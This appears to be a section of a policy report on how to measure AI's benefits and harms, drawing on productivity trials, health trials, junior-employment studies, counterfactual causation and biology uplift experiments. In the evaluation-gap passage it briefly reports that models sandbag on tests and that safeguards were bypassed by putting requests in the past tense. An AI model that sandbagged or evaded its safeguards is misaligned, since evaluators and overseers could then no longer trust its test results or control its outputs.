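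Released software then needs users. Demirer and colleagues looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that the number of new apps had grown in most of them since mid-2025. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, had not risen in any. The researchers could not tell whether the apps were poor or people were slow to discover the good ones.

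Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own staff, where much of the benefit may lie. Downloads show only that people tried an app, and an app with few downloads may be very useful to those who use it.

### When people misjudge their own gain

People's own estimates of how much AI helps them are easy to collect but can be very wrong. In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

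The slowdown is out of date because it was measured with the tools of early 2025. In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). AI reduced task times by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

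METR does not trust these figures either, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, and 30% to 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. A developer might finish half of her tasks in half the time with AI and the rest no faster. If she held back the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial would show no effect. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also deterred some developers. Those who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

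For these reasons METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than the trial recorded. Such trials become harder to run as AI improves, because people give up more by working without it. METR's ideas for solving this include shorter trials with higher pay. METR could also have some developers use AI for all their tasks and others for none, but even fewer people might then agree to take part.

In the meantime, METR has returned to surveys, with more careful questions. In early 2026 it asked 349 technical workers about speed and value separately (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but put the increase in the value of the work at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The two can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour when she would never have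 bothered to spend days making it herself.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed AI had multiplied the value of their work by ten or more. It could see public work by only two of them, and was confident both had exaggerated.

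### What people would accept to give AI up

Many people use chatbots for free, so their spending is a poor measure of how much they benefit. Economists instead try to estimate consumer surplus, the value people get from a service beyond what they pay for it. They do this by asking how much money people would accept to go without it.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 2,000 American users in March 2026. They offered each person one randomly chosen sum, from $1 to $500, to give up all AI tools for a month. From the share who refused at each price they drew a demand curve, and the area under it gave the average value. They then multiplied this by the number of users and by 12 months:

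$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 = about $172 billion a year

The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, a page that tracks the figure over time, gives a latest estimate of $183 billion for July 2026. Individual valuations fell slightly between March and July, so the growth over those months came from new users.

Users' valuations vary widely around the average. In March the median was $11.48, so half of all users would have stopped for a month for that amount or less. The median for 2025 was lower still, though the paper gives it as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another. In the figures Collis presented with an earlier estimate, of $97 billion for 2024, only 55.9% of users would rather keep the tools than receive $1.

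In March, 12% of respondents refused even $500. They contribute at least 0.12 × $500 = $60 to the average of $124.50, or nearly half of it. The researchers capped values at $500. If all of these respondents would have held out for $1,000, a cap of $1,000 would have raised the average to about $185 and the total to about $255 billion. The headline figure therefore depends heavily on a small group of people and on the researchers' choice of cap.

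Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people often answer differently when real money is at stake. METR's respondents said they would give up a median of 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools for that month, and some named more than they earned. METR considers this weak evidence. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that their estimate leaves out effects such as addiction and the loss of expertise. It also leaves out AI built into other services, which respondents may not have had in mind.

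The value of AI to each user is not always a gain to society. A jobseeker may be unwilling to give up AI because other applicants use it to polish their applications. If all the applicants stopped using it, she might lose very little. Adding up the payment each person would demand to give up AI while others kept using it therefore counts some of this competition as a benefit.

The estimate shows that many people believe they gain from AI, and that a minority believe they gain a great deal. The year-to-year changes are probably more reliable than the total, because most of the errors are likely to be similar in each survey.

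### Health: better evidence, smaller claims

Health has some of the best evidence of benefit, because researchers can assign patients or clinicians at random and then find out who fell ill. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. The AI was specialised software for reading mammograms, not general-purpose AI. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, the software determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

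With AI support, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. To see whether they were also missing fewer dangerous cancers, the researchers counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This rules out an increase of more than 20%, which was the researchers' aim, but does not show a decrease. Lund University nevertheless announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", although the difference, 82 interval cancers against 93, could easily be due to chance.

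Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5% of the cancers with AI and 73.8% without. Together with the number of interval cancers, these percentages imply that radiologists found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, which is 76 more at screening but only 11 fewer afterwards. Without AI, doctors might have found many of the other 65 at a later screening, in which case those women may have gained from earlier treatment. Some of the tumours may have been growing too slowly ever to cause trouble, and those women would have been better off not knowing. Only longer follow-up can show how many cancers were of each kind. Even so, equally safe screening with 44% less reading is a real benefit where radiologists are scarce.

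*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, provide much of Kenya's primary care. The researchers gave 52 of 103 officers, chosen at random, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that read their notes as they worked and flagged possible mistakes. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit.

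A panel of doctors who reviewed 2,000 of the visits judged the diagnoses, notes and treatment plans to be better with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with AI and 2.0% without. Failure included missed diagnoses, emergency care and symptoms that sent the patient back to the clinic. Some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

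A moderate benefit is therefore still possible. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, and it had too few patients to detect a much smaller effect. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to measure a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions.

The officers also ignored much of the advice. The panel examined 1,000 cases in which the assistant had given its most serious warning. It considered the advice at least mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, but the officers followed it fully in only 19.5%. If the assistant was usually right, the clinics could perhaps gain more by changing how officers respond to warnings than by buying a better model.

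There was a small financial gain whether or not patients recovered sooner. The model cost about 4 cents per patient, excluding setup and maintenance, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents.

### The study that MIT disowned

In November 2024 a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a paper that seemed to trace the benefits of AI from use to new products. According to the paper, a large American company had given an AI tool to more than 1,000 scientists, who discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and developed 17% more new products. Prominent economists praised the paper, and newspapers reported it widely.

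In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the data or the findings and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. It did not explain what was wrong, citing student privacy.

For six months, an official who wanted evidence that AI speeds up science could have cited the paper in good faith. Its figures were precise and plausible, and they covered the stages for which evidence is hardest to find. The paper did not name the company, so readers could not check that the experiment had taken place.

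Outsiders cannot fully check some of the better software studies either. He and colleagues published their statistical code, but the company they studied is anonymous and its data are private. Demirer and colleagues relied partly on Microsoft's internal records. Nothing suggests that either study is unsound, but a government that plans to base a decision on private data should first ask for an independent researcher to examine them. The Kenyan trial is easier to check because the researchers registered it publicly, published their analysis plan and promised to release anonymised data within a year.

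### Why no database of benefits exists

Nobody keeps a public record of AI's benefits comparable to the incident databases. Part of the reason is that a benefit is rarely an event that someone could report. For example, a woman whose cancer was found in AI-supported screening cannot know whether two radiologists would have found it without AI. An open register would also fill up with companies' own success stories. The nearest equivalent is probably the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's running estimate of AI's value to users.

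Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a US Senate committee that researchers have now used trials, natural experiments and surveys to study the benefits of generative AI in customer support, software, legal analysis, writing and education. But they choose what to study and measure different things at different times, so nobody can add up their results to find the total benefit or tell whether it is growing.

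As a result, critics in public debates about AI tend to name victims, while supporters tend to cite averages, company announcements and forecasts of economic growth. A named victim is usually more persuasive than an average, even when a small gain for each of 100 million people would outweigh the harm. But the lack of a record of benefits can also favour AI, because a government committee can describe a benefit it hopes for as though people already had it, and few readers will be able to object.

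One reply is that prices already reflect benefits. A company that pays $856 a month for each developer's AI tools presumably expects to gain more than that, and it can cancel if it doesn't. It has its own money at stake, unlike someone answering a survey. This is a good argument where businesses buy AI for their own use and can see the results.

What people pay measures benefit much less well when a service is free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate of $14.2 billion for the main AI companies' worldwide consumer revenue in 2025, less than a tenth of their estimate of the annual value to American users alone. Gross domestic product largely misses the difference because it counts what people pay. Prices also reflect what buyers expect to gain, and those expectations can be wrong. Developers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their own working speed by about 40 percentage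 points.

A price also leaves out gains and losses to people who take no part in the sale. A hospital that buys screening software can see from its own records how much reading time it saves. But the price doesn't show whether patients live longer, and the hospital may renew the contract for years without finding out.

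## Whether AI made the difference, and for whom

A hospital that tracked how long its patients lived would still have to work out how long they would have lived without AI software. Under a counterfactual test, an event is a harm or a benefit of AI only if things would have gone differently without AI. Courts use a similar rule, the "but for" test, to decide whether a defendant caused an injury. The counterfactual test is hard to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened, and because "without AI" can mean several things.

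### A fraud and two conversations

Suppose a fraudster uses AI to imitate a man's voice on the phone and persuades the man's mother to send $5,000. Without AI, the fraudster would have pretended to be from the tax office and got $2,000. AI has cost her $3,000, although a database would record an AI fraud of $5,000. If the tax story would also have got $5,000, AI made no difference to her. It may still have made a difference to other people, if the software let the fraudster call a thousand families in the time he would have needed to call ten.

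Suppose a woman who is thinking about suicide has nobody else to turn to, so she writes to a chatbot and gets a useless reply. The reply did her no harm compared with having no chatbot, unless it made her feel worse, but it may have led to her death if a better chatbot would have urged her to call a crisis line. A government deciding whether to allow such chatbots should compare them with no chatbot, and one deciding whether to make companies improve them should compare them with a better one. The estimate that chatbots gave about 4 million failed responses to people seeking support in 2025 is relevant only to the second decision.

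A man in the same position gets a good reply from a chatbot and calls the crisis line. If he would otherwise have spoken to nobody, the chatbot may have saved his life. The transcript would be the same if he would otherwise have called his sister, who would have come over and stayed with him, but then the chatbot may have done him little good or even some harm.

Randomised trials measure AI's average effect by comparing groups, but they cannot identify the people for whom AI made the difference.

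### When either cause would have been enough

Philosophers have a more basic objection to the test. If two people carelessly start separate fires that reach a house at the same moment, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, the house would still have burned if one of the fires had never started. The test therefore implies that neither fire caused the damage, which philosophers call overdetermined. David Lewis, the best-known defender of a counterfactual theory of causation, revised his theory several times to deal with cases in which a backup cause would have done the same damage. Some legal theorists prefer to ask whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. Each fire passes this second test, since dry weather and a wooden house would not have been enough without a fire.

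AI companies can easily be in the same position as the two fire-starters. Suppose two companies release equally good voice-cloning tools. With neither tool there would be 1,000 frauds a year, and with either or both there are 1,400. If one company withdrew its tool, fraudsters would switch to the other, so each company can truthfully say that its tool makes no difference. But withdrawing both would prevent 400 frauds. A government that assessed the tools one at a time would put their combined effect at zero. Assessments of marginal risk, which compare a model with what is already available, can mislead officials in the same way if they cover only single releases.

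The objection is a good reason not to rely on the "but for" test alone when deciding liability. American courts have generally held a careless fire-starter liable even when another careless person's fire would have done the same damage. For statistics, the counterfactual is still the right measure, as long as it removes all the interchangeable tools together. If a government added up every loss for which a court might hold an AI company responsible, the total could be much larger than the loss the government could have prevented.

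Courts and statisticians can also disagree when there is only one cause to consider. If the tools raise the number of frauds from 1,000 to 1,400, and nothing distinguishes the additional 400 from the rest, the chance that any given victim lost money because of the tools is 400 ÷ 1,400, or 29%. A court that requires each victim to show that the tools more likely than not caused the loss would reject all 1,400 claims. If frauds had risen to 2,500, the chance would be 60%, and all 2,500 victims could win, including the 1,000 who would have lost money anyway. A court could avoid both results by awarding each victim a share of the loss equal to the probability that the tools caused it.

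### The missing junior jobs

The best-known dispute over whether AI has harmed a particular group concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow the same set of firms, which together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and divided them into fifths.

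Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

Young people's employment in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Nearly half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The gap also counts some people twice. A graduate who takes a warehouse job because no software company would hire her lowers employment in the exposed occupations and raises it in the less exposed ones.

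The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring rather than dismissals. The researchers also used Anthropic's data on how people use its model, Claude, to separate occupations in which AI mostly does the task from those in which it mostly assists a person. Young people's employment fell in the first group but showed no such pattern in the second.

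*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) argues that much of what looks like the effect of AI is the effect of remote work. Junior employees who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so firms may prefer experienced workers. The occupations easiest to do remotely are also mostly the ones most exposed to AI. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they were identical. Software developers are near the top of both, and janitors near the bottom. Anyone who looks only at AI exposure will therefore blame AI for some of the damage that remote work did.

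To separate the two, Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires, mostly from online résumés, and 407 million job advertisements from the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. They estimated the effects of the two kinds of exposure separately, then together. The figures below come from their comparison of occupations within states, and show how much the junior share of new hires fell for each standard-deviation increase in exposure.

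| | Estimated alone | Estimated together |
|---|---:|---:|
| Remote-work exposure | 1.69 points | 1.42 points |
| AI exposure | 1.34 points | 0.41 points |

They also found that employers that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired a smaller share of juniors than similar employers that had not. They had no equivalent record of which firms adopted AI, so they could test only the remote-work explanation against what firms actually did.

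Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied by making similar adjustments to the payroll data. The next table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

| Adjusted for | Gap in growth | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 18 points | 11 to 25 |
| Exposure to interest rates | 18 points | 10 to 26 |
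| Remote work | 15 points | 6 to 24 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points | −1 to 19 |
| All three | 8 points | −3 to 19 |

Remote work makes little difference here. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. The disagreement therefore probably comes from the data. Payroll records give a worker's age, while Lambert and Schindler inferred seniority from job titles and work histories.

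Education makes a much larger difference, and it is hard to know whether to adjust for it. Adjusting removes part of AI's effect if AI replaces the kind of knowledge people learn at university. But if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, not adjusting attributes the pandemic's effect to AI. The figures are compatible with both explanations.

There are two further reasons not to treat the 19% as the effect of AI. First, exposed occupations had boomed during the pandemic and were already losing ground before ChatGPT, although by November 2022 they had only returned to where they were before the boom, and they later fell well below that. Second, the gap is much smaller in a national census survey, which shows about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data for the same years. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial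 services, but not for education, health and public administration. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive, not causal.

### What unemployment figures add

*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports that Fairlie and Wu found no significant increase in unemployment among recent American graduates relative to other workers. This does not contradict the payroll study, because graduates who work in a café or go back to university don't count as unemployed. But it is evidence against the idea that AI has put large numbers of graduates out of work.

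Unemployment among recent graduates was still fairly high in March 2026, at 5.6% compared with 4.2% for all workers (Fortune, 2026). The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not responsible, because unemployment also rose among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in exposed occupations. But young people without degrees are an imperfect comparison group, because the gap in the payroll data also appears among occupations that employ few graduates.

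Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York compared younger and older workers while holding AI exposure constant, and estimated that remote work could account for as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to The Daily Upside. AI could still account for more than the other 36%, because the two causes may have worked together. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* suggests that remote work turned junior jobs into separate written tasks, which are easier to hand to AI. If firms cut junior jobs only where remote work and AI were both present, preventing either one would have saved all of those jobs, so each would account for 100% of the loss.

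Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the explanations:

- Occupations that are exposed to only one of the two changes. Bank tellers and receptionists are exposed to AI but can rarely work from home, while therapists and lawyers can work from home but are less exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found slower growth in exposed jobs even among those that people cannot do remotely, which is one of the better arguments for an effect of AI.
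- Records of which firms adopted AI, and when, alongside their remote-work policies. The payroll records are anonymous, so the Stanford researchers could not add this information. Firms that adopt AI early may also differ in other ways, so random or staggered introduction would be better still.
- What happens when firms bring staff back to the office. If remote work is the main cause, junior hiring should recover there. If AI is, it should keep falling in the tasks that AI learns to do.
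- Graduates' subjects. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, measure exposure from the jobs that graduates in each subject used to enter before AI tools spread, so the measure cannot reflect students' later reactions to AI.

Both explanations predict that young workers will suffer most, so the age gap does not distinguish between them. The contrast between occupations where AI does the task and those where it assists is more useful, because remote work does not obviously explain it. Managers' answers also suggest that AI plays some part. Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine that they needed more capacity, and randomly varied the tasks involved. On a five-point scale, managers were 0.54 points more willing to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the tasks were standardised than when they needed judgement. But these were hypothetical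 choices rather than actual hiring decisions.

AI has probably reduced junior hiring in some American office jobs, but nobody can yet say by how much. On this evidence, a government could reasonably pay for better records, but it could not claim to know how many jobs a rule on AI would save.

### An enzyme found twice

Claims of benefit have the same problem. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an unusual system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, the company's biologists asked Claude to search a huge DNA database for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours and narrowed the candidates down to 20. One agent identified a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.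 The pattern resembles the bacterial system from which scientists developed the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but nobody has yet shown what the new system does or that it can edit genes.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same system for four years and had found the pattern more than a year earlier. They had not published it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. Mestre worries that Anthropic trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there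 is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

People have mostly argued about whether Claude would have found the pattern without Mestre's work. Outsiders could learn more from the exact prompts, the agents' logs and an audit of the training data. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model trained before Mestre's group first shared its findings. If that model found the pattern, Claude did not need the group's help, but a failure would not settle the question because the older model might have been too weak.

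The benefit to the world, however, depends on whether anyone would have known about the system without Claude's search. It seems they would have, even if Anthropic is right about everything else, because a group in Copenhagen had already found it and would presumably have published. In that case, the search made the knowledge available sooner by however long publication would have taken. Claude may also have sped up Mestre's own work, in which case some of the benefit of AI came through him.

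Claude could therefore deserve credit for an independent discovery that made little difference. The analysis took 21 hours, and Anthropic says such work can take an experienced scientist weeks or months. That speed may be better evidence of future benefit than the enzyme is. If similar searches find things that nobody else is about to publish, the gain could be large.

### Effects with no date and no comparison group

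The enzyme and the junior jobs can at least be counted. Gradual changes that affect everyone, such as a loss of trust, a decline in skills or a concentration of power, are much harder to attribute to AI.

Comparing AI users with non-users may not reveal a change that AI causes in both groups. Suppose that trust in news falls from 60 to 50 on some scale among users, and from 60 to 52 among non-users. AI may have caused the whole fall in both groups, since non-users also see fake videos, or something else may have caused the 8-point fall that they share. The difference between the groups is 2 points in either case.

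AI's effect on skills is hard to trace because it is delayed. A firm that gives its simple work to AI saves money this year and can still hire experienced staff whom other firms trained. If most firms do the same, there may be too few experienced people ten years later. Each decision not to hire a trainee would have had too small an effect to notice, and many other things will have changed by then.

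Concentration of power can also reinforce itself. Whittlestone and Clarke describe how companies with the largest market share have the most data, computing power and talent, which help them build better products and win more of the market. Each customer may gain from choosing the best product, and an official who examined each sale separately would find no harm.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, concludes from effects like these that risk-based regulation rests on a mistaken premise. Such regulation sorts AI systems into categories and puts stricter rules on the riskier ones. Paz argues that harm often emerges from interactions among systems, firms and users that may each be harmless alone, and that it may appear late and far from its source. Companies also adapt to rules, for example by splitting a high-risk product into parts that each fall below the threshold, so compliance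 improves while the harm moves elsewhere. He thinks better risk assessments would not help, because risk does not belong to a single system. He wants governments to map how the parties interact, simulate policies in advance and revise them often.

Paz is right that a list of risky products will miss harms that no single product causes, and that a government watching only the products on its list will not see harm move to others. But he gives no data on how much harm moves. If a rule prevents 60 units of harm in one place and 20 reappear elsewhere, total harm still falls by 40. Many harms are also much simpler than his account suggests. Driverless cars crash at a rate that officials can measure, and a chatbot that recommends the wrong dose of a drug is dangerous because of what it tells people.

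His alternative also needs much of the knowledge that is missing. Simulating how firms will respond to a rule requires assumptions about their behaviour, and if the system is as unpredictable as he believes, the simulation may be wrong too. Paz keeps risk assessment as one part of a broader analysis. His argument therefore supports adding measures of whole markets and populations to risk-based regulation, but gives little reason to abandon that regulation.

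### Who gains and who loses

Even a perfect measurement of AI's total effect would leave open who gains and who loses. In this invented example, AI changes the yearly incomes of 1,000 people in one profession:

| Group | People | Change for each | Total change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Experienced workers | 900 | +$1,000 | +$900,000 |
| New entrants | 100 | −$5,000 | −$500,000 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | +$400 on average | +$400,000 |

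The average effect can be positive, with nine people in ten gaining, even if every new entrant loses. The payroll data show a similar pattern. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% from November 2022 to June 2026, while employment of the youngest workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 11%. These workers are such a small share of the total that their losses have little effect on it.

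A government can look for hidden losers by breaking the figures down by age, sex, income or region, but any group can contain a smaller one that fares differently. If officials try enough groups, chance alone will make some look like losers. They should choose most of the groups in advance, starting with those they have reason to worry about. Whittlestone and Clarke note, for example, that facial recognition has performed many times worse on darker faces, and that marginalised people are less likely to be able to afford benefits such as personalised healthcare.

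In the invented profession, the experienced workers could cover the entrants' entire $500,000 loss by giving up about $556 each, and each would still be about $444 better off. Some economists count a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way, whether or not they do. But unless the experienced workers actually pay, the entrants are still worse off.

Without compensation, whether the change is good on balance depends on how much a dollar lost by an entrant matters compared with a dollar gained by an experienced worker. It is good only if the entrant's dollar counts for less than 1.8 times as much (900,000 ÷ 500,000). Someone who cares only about total income would use a weight of 1 and accept the change, while someone who thinks money matters more to people who have less might use a weight of 2 or 3 and would reject it. Others would object to any change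 that puts all the losses on people just starting out, whatever the total.

No measurement can show which weight is right, even if everyone accepts every figure in the table. A government could survey people to find out which weight most of them prefer, but nine tenths of this profession gain from the change, and the new entrants might reasonably object to letting that majority decide.

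## Anticipated effects: tests, trials and forecasts

A rule that a government writes today will mostly affect AI systems that nobody has used yet. To decide whether the rule is worth having, the government needs some estimate of what those systems will do. There are four main ways to get one, listed here in order of how far they reach beyond what anyone has observed:

- Capability tests measure what a model can do on a set of tasks.
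- Human trials measure what people can do with the model's help.
- Step models break a possible effect into stages, estimate the probability of each, and multiply.
- Forecasts ask people to judge the probability or size of an effect directly.

A capability test provides solid evidence about a model but little about society. Forecasts can cover the whole economy or the rest of the century, but may be based on almost no evidence.

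### Capability tests and the evaluation gap

Most capability tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models. Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, but they do not reliably predict how a system will behave, or what effects it will have, once people are using it. Bengio and colleagues call this the evaluation gap and give three causes.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. For example, a model can often use a shortcut to find the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Models also sometimes perform below their real ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and they now distinguish tests from real use more often than before. A developer could therefore miss a dangerous ability.

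*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a guide for policymakers, uses the example of GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only about 65% of them right. A high score is good evidence that a model can answer multiple-choice questions in those three sciences. It is weaker evidence of ability in science generally, because the benchmark leaves out fields such as medicine and engineering and has no open-ended questions. It is very little evidence of a general ability to reason, though some developers have presented it that way. Officials can catch this kind of overstatement by asking what the developer claims, what the test measured, and whether the results support the claim.

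The second cause is that even a sound benchmark may not predict what happens in real use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

The third is that general-purpose AI has too many uses for anyone to test them all, and small changes in the wording of a request can change how a model responds. Researchers have got past some models' safeguards simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

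All three causes apply to benefits as well. Passing a medical exam does not show that a model makes patients healthier. In the Kenyan trial, doctors judged the treatment plans to be better with AI, but the researchers could not show that patients recovered more often.

Governments are trying to improve the tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* (2026), a guest post on the OECD's AI website, counts 11 jurisdictions with a safety institute or similar body that tests models. It recommends testing systems throughout their lives, not just before release. That would help most with the second cause and less with the third, since testers would still find some failures only after users had.

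### Marginal risk

Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would not show its marginal risk, which also depends on what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this idea central to the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), a paper about models that anyone can download. They ask anyone who claims such a model is dangerous to identify the threat, estimate the risk that exists without the model, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the risk the model adds, consider how easily the defences could adapt, and state the remaining uncertainties.

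A language model can write convincing scam emails tailored to a particular victim, but so can a person, and email providers already block many malicious messages. An experiment that shows only that the model's emails are convincing therefore does not establish that more people will lose money.

In its simplest form, the calculation is:

marginal risk = (probability of harm with the model − probability of harm with existing tools) × severity

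Suppose a model raises the yearly probability of some attack from 2% to 3%, and the attack would do 10,000 units of harm. The total risk is then 300 units a year, and the marginal risk, which is the part the model adds, is 100. By restricting the model, a government could remove at most those 100 units. It would need some other policy to deal with the remaining 200.

An estimate of marginal risk depends heavily on what counts as an existing tool. A developer who compares each new model with the latest rival may truthfully report a small marginal risk every time. But if ten releases each raise the probability of harm by a tenth, the probability ends up 2.6 times as high as at the start (1.1 to the tenth power). Governments should therefore also compare the risk with its level at a fixed date, such as the year before the first of these models came out.

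### A trial with 153 novices

The best way to find out what a model adds is to give it to some people and not to others. Several governments and AI companies worry that AI will help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices with relevant laboratory skills. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 the internet alone. The participants worked on five laboratory tasks for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, without human guidance.

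The trial's main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to show whether AI helped or hindered. The 95% interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate.

The researchers had expected many more successes. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with tasks this hard, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence.

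The researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimate that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at all at 86%. People with AI also got further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

The trial neither rules out a risk nor proves one, though an official could quote the 5.2% and the 6.6% to argue that there was no risk, or the 1.4 to argue that the risk was proven. The trial did not rule out a doubling, and the intermediate steps suggest that AI gave some help. The interval around the 1.4 includes the possibility of no effect, and the researchers devised the combined analysis only after so few people had completed the sequence. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, equip a laboratory or combine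 the tasks into a single project, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that they could cause a disaster.

The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 multiplied a novice's chances at such tasks by five or ten. This is useful because computer-based experiments had pointed to much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted, the novices with AI beat the experts.

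The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one sensitive laboratory procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

The gap between 1.4 and 4 or 5 probably exists partly because people can know what to do without being able to do it. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it let them watch somebody work. The studies also used different people and tasks, so the comparison is rough. The gap may not last. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often did better alone than the novices using them, so people could get more help from the same models by learning to use them better.

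The results of a trial like this also go out of date quickly. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. By then developers had released newer models, and novices had had more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. If someone repeated the trial every year with the same tasks and many more people, governments could at least see whether the uplift was growing.

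### Cyber tests and what followed them

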